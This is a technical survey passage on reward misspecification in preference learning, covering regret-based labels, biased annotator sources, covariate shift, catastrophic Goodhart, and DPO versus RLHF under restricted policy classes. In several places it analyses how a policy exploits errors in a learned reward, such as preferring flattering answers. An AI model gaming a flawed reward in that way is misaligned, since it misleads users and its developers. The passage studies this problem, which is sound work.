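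The learner can also be wrong about which options the person had. Suppose a shopper buys peanuts because the shop has run out of the cashews she prefers. A robot that thinks the cashews were on the shelf infers that she likes peanuts better. In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) show that in the most extreme case, the person's choice is the worst option, under the true reward, in the set the robot assumes, so the robot updates strongly towards the opposite of that reward. They find that other errors about the options do much less harm, and suggest deliberately erring towards the safer kinds. Pairwise comparison avoids most of this problem, because the learner knows which two responses the annotator saw.

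When annotators compare clips of behaviour, as they did for Christiano and colleagues, learning from their choices requires an assumption about what makes one clip "better". The usual assumption is that annotators tend to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. Knox and colleagues have studied an alternative in which annotators tend to prefer the clip with lower regret, which is how far the behaviour falls short of the best available from the clip's starting point.

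If annotators judge clips by regret but the learner assumes they judge by total reward, the learned reward can have the wrong sign. Suppose a driver's true reward is −1 per step. In one clip, a car starts one step from its destination but takes three steps to get there, for a total reward of −3 and a regret of 2. In the other, a car starts five steps away and drives straight there, for a total reward of −5 and a regret of 0. Annotators who judge by regret with a logistic link prefer the five-step clip 88% of the time. To fit that rate with a single value per step, a learner that assumes they judge by total reward must score the five-step clip 2 higher than the three-step clip, so it estimates the reward per step as +1.

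This confusion also disappears when people compare two responses to the same prompt. Both responses start from the same point, so the one with the higher reward always has the lower regret, and the difference in regret is the same size as the difference in reward.

### Reviewers with no reward in common

The work discussed so far models one person, or one kind of person. Yang, Sen and Sanghavi (2023) note in *Contextual Set Selection Under Human Feedback With Model Misspecification* that different reviewers may judge different items, so a consistent reward model may not exist. In each round, their learner shows k of m options, such as films or adverts, and receives a noisy score for each one shown. Scores are linear in d features up to an error of at most ε. This error can change from round to round and depend on what else the learner shows.

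C²UCB, the combinatorial counterpart of LinUCB, is near-optimal when ε is 0. For any ε above 0, Yang and colleagues construct a problem in which its regret is proportional to kT, with a constant that doesn't shrink with ε. They adapt the problem on which LinUCB fails, and the learner again spends the second half of the run choosing options worth 0 over options worth ½. That gives a regret of kT/4 rather than the kT/2 stated in the paper, but it is still proportional to kT. When ε is smaller, the run must be longer before C²UCB fails this way.

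MC²UCB adds the same allowance for past errors that repairs LinUCB, and its regret is of order

d√(kT) + kε√d · T,

up to logarithms. When ε is unknown, running copies with different guesses again gives the same order.

Yang and colleagues tested both algorithms on MovieLens, a dataset of about a million film ratings. For each of 300 test users, the learner recommended 30 films at a time and counted ratings of 4 or 5 as successes. On the unaltered ratings, MC²UCB was only slightly more accurate than C²UCB. Its advantage was large only when the experimenters replaced the first 25 rounds of feedback with responses based on a randomly generated user's preferences. The mismatch between a linear model and real ratings therefore did fairly little harm here, and the severe failure occurred only with artificial feedback. Because each run followed a single user, the experiment resembles two people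 sharing an account more than a panel of reviewers who disagree.

### How much deviation several sources can have

Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, ask what a learner gains from M sources that all judge the same comparisons, such as several annotators or a mix of people and reward models. In each of K episodes, every source says whether the learner's behaviour beats that of a fixed reference policy. An ideal judge would say yes with probability p*, and source m says yes with probability p^m. The analysis assumes that for every source

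Σ_k | p^m_k − p*_k | ≤ ω.

The deviations can depend on everything that has happened so far, as long as their total stays below ω. Regret is the shortfall in the ideal judge's probability of preferring the learner to the reference. When the learner knows how its actions change the situation, and ignoring factors for the number of features, the regret is of order

√(K/M) + ω,

and no algorithm can do better in the worst case, up to logarithms. More sources average out the noise in the first term but do nothing about the second. With 10,000 comparisons and four sources, the terms are equal at ω = 50, an average deviation of half a percentage point. With 100 sources they are equal at a tenth of a point.

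The proof that ω is unavoidable uses sources whose answers give no information about which action is better. Suppose the ideal judge prefers one of two actions to the reference 55% of the time and the other 50% of the time, while every source prefers each action to the reference 50% of the time. Over 10,000 episodes, this discrepancy is within a budget of ω = 500. The learner can only guess which action is better, so it loses 250 on average, however many sources it consults.

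Pooling the labels as if they were unbiased can be much worse. Shi and colleagues construct a case where an optimistic learner that pools them this way has regret of order ω√K, or 5,000 for ω = 50 and K = 10,000 episodes. As with LinUCB, a small bias can push the truth out of the learner's confidence set. Their algorithm gives less weight to comparisons whose outcome was very uncertain when it made them, because a biased answer there would shift the fit most. *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* (Di, He and Gu, 2024) uses a similar uncertainty weighting against an adversary who flips some of the labels.

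The assumption about ω is strict. Annotators who answer at random 10% of the time shift a true win rate of 99.3% by 4.9 points, so ω must be at least about 490 to cover 10,000 such comparisons. Any persistent bias makes ω grow in proportion to the number of episodes K, and the guarantee then allows a constant loss per episode. The learner also needs an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee fails if the true value exceeds it. If the learner must also learn how its actions change the situation, the regret gains a term of order √(H²d³K) for H steps per episode and d features of the dynamics. Adding more sources doesn't reduce this term. With ten steps and five features, it exceeds the largest possible regret for the first 12,500 episodes. The term doesn't arise for language models, because the effect of adding a word to the text is known exactly.

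The budget also assumes that one judge is ideal. In the Pell Grants example, the analyst would have to choose whether the majority or the minority of students defines p*, and would then treat the other group's preference as imperfection. Shi and colleagues leave the case of several true objectives to future work.

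## How errors in a learned reward become losses in the policy

A reward model can be accurate on average over the annotators' comparisons and still lead to a bad policy. Optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates, and these may be rare in the comparisons.

### A small average error and a large loss

Suppose a language model gives a plain answer to a question 99% of the time and a flattering one 1% of the time. The true reward is 1 for plain answers and 0 for flattering ones. Developers draw both responses in each comparison from this model, and the fitted reward is 1 for plain answers but 2 for flattering ones.

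Only about 2% of the comparisons pair a plain answer with a flattering one. On these, the fitted model predicts that the plain answer wins 27% of the time, but the true rate is 73%. On the rest it correctly predicts 50%, so its average error in win probability over all comparisons is less than one percentage point. A policy that maximises the fitted reward always chooses the flattering answer and loses 1 unit of true reward per prompt, the largest loss possible in this example.

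A KL penalty prevents this only if its weight β is large enough. The Gibbs policy for the fitted reward produces a flattering response 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2, and 99.6% at β = 0.1.

The learned reward's mean squared error on a policy's own responses is at most C times its mean squared error in training, where C is the largest ratio between a response's probability under the policy and its probability in the training data. For the policy that always flatters, C is 100. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Online Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) bounds this ratio for a Gibbs policy by e^(2B/β) when rewards lie between −B and B and the data come from the reference policy. For B = 1, the bound is 7.4 at β = 1 and about 485 million at β = 0.1, so at β = 0.1 a small training error guarantees almost nothing about the error on the policy's own responses.

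### Why more data may not remove the error

With enough comparisons, a well-specified model would stop overrating flattery, but a misspecified one may never stop. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* (Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy, 2024) studies this problem for learners that observe noisy rewards. The distribution of inputs changes between training and deployment (covariate shift), but the true reward function stays the same. The model class contains a function f̄ within ε of the true reward everywhere.

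Their worst case uses only two functions. In the following version, 99% of the responses in the training data are A and 1% are B.

| | A | B | Mean squared error in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0.60 | 0.30 | – |
| f̄ | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.0025 |
| Other function | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.0024 |

Even with unlimited data, least squares selects the other function because its training error is slightly lower. The greedy policy then always gives B and loses 0.30, although f̄ ranks A first. The selected function's squared error on B is 0.24, about 96 times that of f̄.

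For least squares with n examples, the mean squared error after the shift is at most of order

Cε² + C · log|F| / n.

Only the second term shrinks as data accumulate. Amortila and colleagues prove that the error of least squares can come arbitrarily close to Cε² even with unlimited data, so C does multiply the misspecification error.

A Bradley–Terry fit can fail in the same way when there are more than two responses, because it too gives up accuracy on rare pairs to fit common ones better.

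### Fitting only where the candidates disagree

Amortila and colleagues use disagreement-based regression to avoid the factor C in the misspecification term. For each pair of functions f and g, the learner keeps only the training points where their predictions differ by at least 3ε. It computes how much f's squared error exceeds g's on those points, then picks the f whose largest excess over all g is smallest.

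In the example, 3ε is 0.15. The two functions differ by less than this on A (0.05) and by more on B (0.44), so only the data on B count. f̄ is far more accurate on B, so the learner picks it.

Ignoring the other points is safe because a function within 3ε of f̄ is within 4ε of the truth. Where a function differs from f̄ by more than 2ε, f̄ is always the more accurate of the two. No function can therefore gain enough on common responses to make up for a large error on rare ones. The mean squared error after the shift is at most

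17ε² + a term of order C · log|F| / n.

This holds for every deployment distribution with a ratio of at most C, even one that depends on the fitted function, as an optimised policy's does. A greedy policy's loss is at most the sum of the fitted function's root mean squared errors on that policy's responses and on the best policy's responses. With unlimited data and C = 100, the loss is therefore at most 8.2ε, compared with a bound of 20ε for least squares.

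Amortila and colleagues don't know an efficient way to do the method's minimisation, and the amount of data it needs still grows with C. In the hidden-action problem with 10,000 equally common actions, C is 10,000, so the learner needs more data than it would take to try every action once. The method therefore doesn't contradict the lower bound for learners that try only a few actions. When the actions are whole responses from a language model, C can be far larger.

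The method also needs the class to contain a function that is accurate everywhere. If f̄ were missing from the table, the class would still have a small average error in training, but every learner restricted to it would have to use the bad function.

### What a uniform error costs a KL-regularised policy

If the fitted reward r̂ is within ε of the true reward r for every response, the greedy policy can lose up to 2ε. The exact Gibbs policy for r̂ can lose much less under the KL-regularised objective J.

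Fix a prompt, and let π* and π̂ be the Gibbs policies for r and r̂. By the formula for J given earlier, π̂ falls short of π* by β · KL(π̂ ‖ π*). Write Δ = r̂ − r for the error and define

F(s) = log E[ e^(sΔ/β) ],

with the expectation over responses from π*. As s goes from 0 to 1, the Gibbs policy for r + sΔ goes from π* to π̂. The first derivative F′(s) is the mean of Δ/β under that intermediate policy, and the second derivative F″(s) is its variance. The logarithm of π̂/π* is Δ/β − F(1), so averaging over π̂ and integrating by parts gives

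KL(π̂ ‖ π*) = F′(1) − F(1) = ∫₀¹ s · F″(s) ds.

Since Δ lies between −ε and ε, its variance is at most ε², and F″ is at most ε²/β². The integral is then at most ε²/(2β²), and multiplying by β gives

J(π*) − J(π̂) ≤ ε²/(2β).

Suppose two responses have rewards of 0.55 and 0.50, the reference policy gives them equally often, and the fitted rewards are swapped, so ε is 0.05. At β = 1, π* gives the better response 51.25% of the time and π̂ gives it 48.75% of the time. The loss is 0.025 × 0.05 = 0.00125, almost exactly the bound. Both factors are proportional to ε, because a smaller error shifts less probability and each shift loses less reward. A policy that always gives the response with the higher fitted reward would lose 0.05, forty times as much.

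The same error shifts more probability when β is smaller. The loss in J also never exceeds 2ε, so the quadratic bound is tighter only when ε < 4β. With ε = 0.05 and β = 0.01, the quadratic bound is 0.125, which is looser than 2ε = 0.10.

Only the variance of Δ matters, so the constant that comparisons leave undetermined in the fitted reward costs nothing.

### Regret for the policy and regret for its top choice

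Kang distinguishes the loss in J from "temperature-zero" regret, the reward lost by always giving the response with the highest fitted reward. In the example above, the loss in J is 0.00125 per prompt and the temperature-zero regret is 0.05. An ε²/β bound therefore gives no reassurance about a system that developers optimise with a KL penalty but run by always taking the top-ranked response.

Kang studies a loop that samples responses from the current Gibbs policy, collects preferences, refits the reward and repeats. Earlier work showed that this loop's regret in J grows as log T. Kang proves that its temperature-zero regret stays below a fixed limit however long the loop runs. The theorem requires that the reward class contain the true reward and that, on every prompt, the best response's true reward exceed every other response's by at least a fixed margin.

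The remaining regret in J comes from the policy giving responses with slightly wrong probabilities. Kang attributes this regret to the policy's randomness, but the benchmark π* is random too, and a learner that matched it would have no regret.

### Learning the reward while acting

The ε²/(2β) bound assumes that the learner already has a reward function that is accurate everywhere. The 2026 paper by Hong and colleagues on KL-regularised learning asks what happens when it has to find one. Their algorithm, MR-KL-UCB, does the following in each round:

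1. It fits a reward function to the past rewards by least squares.
2. It gives each response a bonus, equal to ε plus a multiple of how much the plausible functions still disagree about that response.
3. It adds the bonus to the fitted reward and clips the result to between 0 and 1.
4. It draws a response from the Gibbs policy for these optimistic rewards and observes its reward.

The analysis assumes that the learner knows ε and observes rewards directly, with noise whose large values are as rare as those of a normal distribution. When ε is unknown, Hong and colleagues suggest running copies with different guesses. For a class of N functions, they claim that with probability at least 1 − δ, the total loss in J is of order

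(1/β) · [ D · log(NT/δ) + Tε² ],

where D is a form of eluder dimension, roughly the number of features d for linear classes. With ε = 0, this is the known logarithmic rate for a well-specified class.

Optimism lets the learner control its loss using only its own data. If the optimistic reward is never below the true one, Δ is never negative. Moving from π* to π̂ then shifts probability towards responses with larger Δ, so the mean of Δ² is highest under π̂. The round's loss is therefore at most 1/(2β) times the mean of Δ² over responses from π̂. The learner tries these responses, so its errors on them shrink as it collects data. The rest of the proof must bound the sum of the squared bonuses.

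### The missing factor

That last step appears to fail when ε > 0. The paper does not include the following check. Misspecification can pull the least-squares fit away from f̄, and the total squared difference between the two on the past data can reach order log(NT/δ) + Tε². The bonus has to allow for this, so Hong and colleagues introduce a tolerance λ that is at least Tε². Their appendix defines the disagreement about a response as the largest difference between two functions whose total squared difference on the past data is at most λ.

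The proof then cites a standard counting argument for the claim that these squared disagreements sum to order D. But the definition of D divides each squared disagreement by λ plus the pair's past squared differences. For the pairs used in the bonus, this divisor is at most 2λ, so the definitions bound the sum only by 2λD. Since λ is at least Tε², the bound again includes a term of order D · Tε².

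A simple case shows that this is more than a loose inequality. With ten actions that share no features, a million rounds and ε = 0.01, λ is at least 100. After n trials of an action, the squared disagreement about it is λ/n, capped at 1. If the learner tries each action 100,000 times, these squares sum to about 7,900 over all ten actions at λ = 100, while D is about 69.

The main text defines the bonus differently, as the ratio used in D multiplied by a factor that grows only as √log(NT/δ). The squares of this bonus do have the claimed sum. But the factor would have to be about √(2λ), which grows as ε√T, to guarantee that the optimistic reward is never too low. So the proof of optimism and the bound on the sum hold for different bonuses.

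If the sum were corrected, the loss from misspecification would be of order D · Tε²/β, up to logarithmic factors. Earlier results suggest this for linear classes, because a learner's predictions can be off by ε√d and the Gibbs policy's loss scales with the square of that error.

### A hidden action under a KL penalty

No proof can establish the claimed rate for every β, because adding a KL penalty to the hidden-action construction of Lattimore and colleagues gives a counterexample. Neither paper includes this step.

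Suppose there are a trillion possible responses, described by ten million features. One response has a reward of 1 and the rest have a reward of 0. These rewards are linear in the features up to an error of ε = 0.0047. The reference policy gives every response the same probability, and β is 0.009. A policy that always gives the good response has a reward of 1 and a penalty of β times the logarithm of a trillion, or 0.25, so the best achievable J is at least 0.75.

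The features don't help the learner find the good response. Over 250 billion rounds, it has at most a one-in-four chance of trying that response even once, so its average reward is at most 0.25. It therefore loses at least 0.5 per round, or 125 billion in total.

To compute the claimed bound, let the class contain one nearly correct function for each place the good response could be. The functions differ by at most 1 on any response and λ is at least Tε², so D is at most 1/ε², about 45,000. With δ = 1% and constants omitted, the claimed bound is about 900 million, less than a hundredth of the unavoidable loss. Increasing the numbers of features and responses together can make the gap as large as desired, so no fixed constant closes it.

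A learner given the right approximate function at the start would lose at most ε²/(2β) = 0.0012 per round. The term Tε²/β corresponds to that learner's loss over T rounds, but here almost all the loss comes from searching for the function.

The conflict arises only when the problem is very large and β is small. With the earlier figures of 10,000 actions, 1,843 features and ε = 0.05, the unavoidable loss over 2,500 rounds at β = 0.0068 is about 310. This is below the claimed misspecification term of about 920, so these figures don't contradict the claim. At β = 1, even the optimal policy almost never gives the hidden response, and failing to find it adds almost no loss. The claimed rate may well be right for large β, but the published proof doesn't establish it there either.

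### Errors with heavy tails

These bounds all require a finite ε. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies reward errors that have no useful upper limit. It writes the fitted reward as the true reward plus an error, and calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−at) with a > 0.

If the fitted reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have an arbitrarily high fitted reward and a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. To construct one, pick a high threshold t and let P(t) be the reference policy's chance of a fitted reward above t. Raise this chance to c/t, keeping the relative probabilities of the responses above t the same. The average fitted reward rises by about c or more, while the KL divergence is roughly

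(c/t) · log( (c/t) / P(t) ).

The table gives the divergence for c = 10.

| Threshold t | Heavy tail, P(t) = t⁻³ | Light tail, P(t) = e⁻ᵗ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.020 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, the policy can get the same gain with almost no divergence from the reference policy by giving an extreme response very rarely. This doesn't reduce the divergence with the light tail, because extreme responses are too improbable under the reference policy.

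If the true reward is light-tailed, a policy with a KL divergence near zero has almost the same average true reward as the reference policy, so the whole gain in fitted reward comes from error. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Changing β doesn't help, because the average of e^(r̂/β) under the reference policy is infinite for every β. The Gibbs formula then has no finite normalising constant, and J for the fitted reward has no maximum.

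Training need not end at one of these policies. Kwa and colleagues think it is more likely that the fitted reward and the KL divergence would both grow, which might still raise the true reward. But if training holds the divergence at a fixed target, they expect the true reward to end up close to its starting level.

Clipping the fitted reward removes the heavy tail, but it can introduce another error. For example, profits from trading shares are heavy-tailed, and an agent with a clipped reward would have no reason to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

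### Light tails are not enough

Kwa and colleagues prove that if the error and the true reward are independent and both light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, then lowering β raises the optimal policy's true reward without limit.

Independence is essential. Suppose the true reward has a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with a standard deviation of 2 when the true reward is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The fitted reward is then correct on average at every level of true reward. But a very high fitted reward is far more likely to come from a large error than from a large true reward, so selecting for it never pushes the average true reward much above 1. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It is 1, because among responses with errors, those with a true reward near 1 need the smallest error to pass a high threshold.)

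Their experiments found little sign of heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the other, Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's rewards for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model looked roughly normal, but its rewards for random strings of tokens were harder to classify. The researchers also searched for token sequences with unusually high rewards. A policy that produced the best one 1% of the time would raise the average reward by less than 0.03, at a KL divergence of about 13. The search could cover only a tiny share of the possible sequences, and results from two models are weak evidence about the reward models that developers use now.

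Light tails also don't explain why, in earlier experiments by Gao and colleagues, optimising a fitted reward too much lowered the true reward. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors in those experiments depended on the true reward, so the policies that exploited the errors also produced worse responses.

Hong and colleagues leave heavy-tailed errors and preference feedback to future work in their analysis of MR-KL-UCB. Extending the analysis to preferences would require converting errors in win rates into errors in reward, and the reward errors can be far larger where the link function is flat.

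## Direct preference optimisation when the policy class is too small

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, replaces the two stages of RLHF with one by fitting the policy to the comparisons without a reward model. Its derivation assumes that the policy class contains every possible distribution over responses, which is not true of any language model. When this assumption fails, DPO can lower the expected reward even with unlimited data from annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

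### From the Gibbs policy to the DPO loss

The derivation starts from the Gibbs form of the optimal policy, solved for the reward:

r(x, y) = β log( π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only reward differences between responses to the same prompt, so the term β log Z(x) cancels. This is convenient, because computing Z(x) would mean summing over all possible responses. What remains gives every win probability in terms of π* and π_ref. DPO then replaces π* with a trainable policy π_θ and chooses θ by maximum likelihood, which means minimising the average over the comparisons of

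−log σ( r̂_θ(x, y_w) − r̂_θ(x, y_l) ), with r̂_θ(x, y) = β log( π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) ).

The function r̂_θ is called the implicit reward. It is positive for responses that training has made more likely and negative for those it has made less likely. At β = 0.1, an implicit reward gap of 1 means that training has changed the ratio of the two responses' probabilities by a factor of about 22,000.

The first equation is the step that requires the policy class to contain every distribution, because π* there is the best of all policies. The best policy in a smaller class usually doesn't satisfy that equation. When it doesn't, its implicit reward differs from the true reward by more than a constant, and fitting implicit rewards to comparisons may not find that policy.

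### The rewards a policy can express

For one prompt and responses of a hundred tokens, a reward function consists of about 10^470 numbers, one for each possible response. The implicit rewards that a policy with eight billion parameters can express form a surface of at most eight billion dimensions in this space. DPO fits a Bradley–Terry model whose scores are these implicit rewards. Gopalan and colleagues show that it therefore finds the KL projection of the true reward onto this surface, with each pair of responses weighted by how often annotators compared it. If the true reward lies on the surface, up to a constant for each prompt, DPO finds the optimal policy. Otherwise, the result depends on those weights.

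The low dimension alone doesn't show that the error is large, since a low-dimensional surface can still pass close to the rewards that matter. Gopalan and colleagues don't measure how close it passes for a real model. A separate reward model has the same limitation, because it also has far fewer parameters than there are responses.

### A reversal with clean data

Their earlier example has rewards of 2, 3 and 1 and policy probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1. With a uniform reference policy, the implicit rewards are βθ, −βθ and 0, up to a constant. The third response therefore always scores halfway between the other two, although its true reward is the lowest. The policy can favour response 1 over response 3 only by ranking response 2 last.

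Suppose nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. Their true rewards differ by 1, so DPO sets βθ close to 1. At β = 10, θ is about 0.1, and responses 1, 2 and 3 have probabilities 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33. Response 2, the best one, is now the least likely, and the expected reward has fallen from 2.00 to 1.97.

The fall is small because the policy hardly moves when β is this large. The table gives exact values for the same example at other values of β. The last column shows the policy in the class that maximises the KL-regularised objective J for the true reward.

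| β | Expected reward after DPO | Expected reward of the best policy in the class |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.97 | 2.02 |
| 1 | 1.85 | 2.42 |
| 0.1 | 2.00 | 3.00 |

At β = 0.1, DPO gives response 1 almost every time, although the class contains a policy that almost always gives response 2.

DPO moves in the wrong direction only when the dataset compares some pairs of responses much more often than others. Comparisons of responses 1 and 3 must make up more than about 65% of the data if the other two pairs are equally common. If developers drew both responses in each comparison from the uniform reference policy, each pair would make up a third of the data, and DPO would improve the policy. But developers who reuse an existing dataset don't control these shares.

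Two-stage RLHF cannot lower the expected reward here if its reward model is accurate. The reference policy is in the class and its KL penalty is zero, so any policy with a higher J must also have a higher expected reward.

Gopalan and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on coverage. *The Importance of Online Data* (2024) shows that DPO needs global coverage, meaning the data must cover the responses of every policy in the class. Suppose the policy class is unrestricted but annotators compare only responses 1 and 2. The DPO loss then depends only on the ratio of those two probabilities, so a policy that gives response 3 99% of the time can still minimise it. Two-stage RLHF avoids this by computing the KL penalty on the policy's own responses. DPO fails in the reversal example even though the reference policy gives every response a probability of one third, so good coverage isn't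 enough to make DPO safe.

### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues' remedy, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable offset δ to the implicit reward of each response. To decide which offsets to allow, they look at what two-stage RLHF does when β is large and the policy stays close to the reference. For a single prompt, the best parameters are then approximately

θ* ≈ θ_0 + (1/β) · F⁻¹ · Σ_y π_ref(y) r(y) ∇log π_ref(y),

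where θ_0 gives the reference policy and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how quickly the policy changes with its parameters. The reward enters only through the sum. Adding an offset δ to the reward therefore leaves the best policy unchanged if

Σ_y π_ref(y) δ(y) ∇log π_ref(y) = 0.

In the example the gradients are 1, −1 and 0, so this condition requires equal offsets for responses 1 and 2. The true rewards split into two parts:

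(2, 3, 1) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (2.5, 2.5, 1).

The first part is the implicit reward for βθ = −0.5, and the second is an allowed offset. AuxDPO fits both together and then discards the offsets. The implicit reward and offsets together can match any reward, so the fit reproduces every win probability, and the result no longer depends on which pair annotators compared most.

This argument depends on the large-β approximation. At β = 10, AuxDPO gives θ = −0.050, close to the best value of −0.053. At β = 1, it gives −0.50, but the best value is about −1.0.

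### Tests on bandits and language models

Gopalan and colleagues ran the example with two sets of comparisons. They also tested IPO, which replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and DPOP, which adds a penalty to keep preferred responses likely. The table gives the expected rewards.

| Method | 50 comparisons of 1 and 3, 5 of each other pair | 10 comparisons of each pair |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 2.00 | 2.00 |
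| DPO | 1.90 | 2.17 |
| IPO | 1.97 | 2.03 |
| DPOP | 1.97 | not reported |
| AuxDPO | 2.20 | 2.20 |

The paper doesn't state β, but minimising the DPO loss exactly with β = 1 reproduces both of its DPO results. At that β, two-stage RLHF with the true reward would reach a reward of 2.42. AuxDPO therefore avoids the reversal but gets only about half of the available gain in reward. Its shortfall in J is smaller, at 2.12 compared with 2.15 for the best policy.

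The language-model tests used Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. One test measured the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's performance on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with ten options per question. The researchers trained the model either on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset, or on MMLU-Pro questions outside the test set.

| Method | Accuracy after training on UltraFeedback | Accuracy after training on MMLU-Pro |
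|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 25.4% | 25.4% |
| DPO | 27.1% | 46.6% |
| IPO | 31.7% | 47.2% |
| DPOP | 32.6% | 48.3% |
| AuxDPO | 39.3% | 52.0% |

A second measure was how often a model gave the better of two responses the higher score. AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve combinations of three models, two benchmarks and the two kinds of training data, although IPO beat AuxDPO in one of them. The differences were largest after training on UltraFeedback. For the smallest model, training on that data with DPO lowered accuracy on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, by 8% relative to the untrained model, while AuxDPO raised it by 18%.

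These gains may not come from correcting misspecification. The model has eight billion parameters but was trained on fewer than a million responses, so the gradients in the condition on δ are probably linearly independent. If so, only zero offsets satisfy the condition exactly on the training data, and AuxDPO becomes DPO. The implementation for large models instead enforces the condition loosely within each batch and keeps the offsets away from zero, so the theory doesn't cover it. An offset for each response could also help by absorbing the effect of mislabelled comparisons.

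AuxDPO also did clearly better than DPO when the researchers trained only the last block of the network or a small adapter. This result does fit the misspecification explanation, because these setups restrict the policy class most. But they didn't include two-stage RLHF as a baseline, so the tests don't show how close AuxDPO comes to the method it approximates. On the largest model, AuxDPO used up to 82 GiB of memory per GPU, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

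### When two-stage RLHF does better

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, compare the two methods with unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation. Both responses in each comparison come from the reference policy, and the paper evaluates each method by J under the true reward.

| Reward class | Policy class | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Contains the true reward | Contains π* | Both methods find π* |
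| Contains the true reward | Too small | RLHF finds the best policy in the class, and DPO may do worse |
| Too small | Contains π* | DPO finds π*, and RLHF may do worse |
| Too small, same as the implicit rewards | Too small | Both methods find the same policy |
| Too small, larger or smaller than the set of implicit rewards | Too small | Either method can win |

One small example covers the second and third rows. Two responses have a reward of 1 and a third has a reward of 0. The reference policy is uniform, and β is 0.1. The policy class again makes the third response's implicit reward the average of the other two. DPO gives the first two responses equal implicit rewards because they are equally good, so the third must have the same implicit reward. The policy therefore stays uniform, with J = 0.67. RLHF with the true reward can instead learn a policy that almost always picks one particular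 good response, which raises J to 0.89.

Now let the policy class contain every distribution, but require the reward model to score the third response as the average of the other two. The fitted reward is constant, so RLHF stays at 0.67, while DPO reaches the optimum of 0.96.

When the reward and policy classes are both too small but express the same rewards, RLHF and DPO maximise the same likelihood over the same functions. The policy class then contains the Gibbs policy for the fitted reward, so RLHF's second stage produces the same policy as DPO. When the classes express different rewards, neither method is always better. In one construction by Shi and colleagues, the reward class contains only one function, which is wrong. Optimising it happens to move the policy away from the bad response, so RLHF reaches 0.73 while DPO stays at 0.67.

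Shi and colleagues argue that policy classes are more likely than reward classes to be too small. A reward model scores a finished response, but a language model chooses one token at a time. Suppose the reward depends only on whether the last line of a solution is correct. The reward model has to check only that line, while the optimal policy's choice of first token depends on how likely the reference model is to reach a correct last line after each possible first token. This may help explain how OpenAI could train InstructGPT's 175-billion-parameter policy with a 6-billion-parameter reward model.

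The same difference can make DPO need more data even when neither class is too small. In a task with two-token responses where only k of d features affect the first token's reward, Shi and colleagues show that the reward model's mean squared error is at most of order √(k log d / n) for n comparisons. DPO's error is at least of order d/n, because it must also learn how the first token affects the second one's reward, which involves all the features. But d/n shrinks faster as n grows, so with d = 1,000 and k = 10, the reward model's bound is lower only up to about 14,000 comparisons, ignoring constants.

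Shi and colleagues tested the comparison on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), using another model's scores as the true reward. They weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. As predicted, RLHF did better with the weak policy and DPO did better with the weak reward model. DPO also did better when both were weak, which is consistent with the theory but not predicted by it. These tests used an online version of DPO that keeps collecting comparisons during training. The models were small, and each experiment used only three random seeds.

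### Comparing the policy's own responses

An identity derived by Shi and colleagues explains when the two methods agree. At any policy π_θ, the gradient of J equals the gradient of

−(1/(4β)) · E[ ( (r(y) − r(y')) − (r̂_θ(y) − r̂_θ(y')) )² ],

where y and y' come from π_θ and their distribution stays fixed while taking the gradient. Optimising J therefore amounts to fitting reward differences by least squares on the current policy's own responses. DPO instead fits them on a fixed set of comparisons, and its logistic loss gives less weight to large gaps.

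A large β keeps the policy close to the reference. If the responses also come from the reference policy and reward gaps are small, DPO nearly matches RLHF, even when the policy class is too small. In the example with rewards 2, 3 and 1, equal numbers of comparisons give βθ = −0.43 for DPO and −0.5 for least squares, so the reversal comes from unequal numbers. In the example by Shi and colleagues, the comparisons are balanced, and the gap appears because β is small enough for the best policy to move far from the reference. At β = 1, the uniform policy would be best in that class, and DPO would lose nothing.

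Online DPO draws new pairs from the current policy during training. Shi and colleagues show that this can help when both classes are too small. In their example, the rewards are 24, 12 and 0, β is 1, and the third response's implicit reward is again the average of the other two. The class also limits the implicit reward gap between the first two responses to 4. When each pair is compared equally often, comparisons between the second and third responses limit the first response's probability, because the policy can favour the second over the third only by ranking the first last. Offline DPO and RLHF with the same restricted scores both reach an expected reward of 15.8. As online DPO makes the first response more common, the other two are compared with each other less often, and the expected reward rises to 21.0.

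But if the first two rewards are both 12, online DPO stays at the uniform policy, with an expected reward of 8.0, while RLHF with the true reward reaches 10.6 in the same class. Shi and colleagues found this numerically using PILAF, a sampling rule designed to make online DPO follow the gradient of J. PILAF draws pairs more often where the link function is flat, which cancels the lower weight that the logistic loss gives to large gaps.

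This correction works only when the implicit reward is close to the true one. If every implicit reward gap is within 0.1 of the true gap, the theorem limits the relative error in each pair's weight to about 5% for rewards between 0 and 1. For rewards between 0 and 5, the limit is about 160%, which is too loose to be useful. A policy class that is too small may not contain any policy whose implicit reward gaps are that close to the true ones.

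### The curvature of the loss

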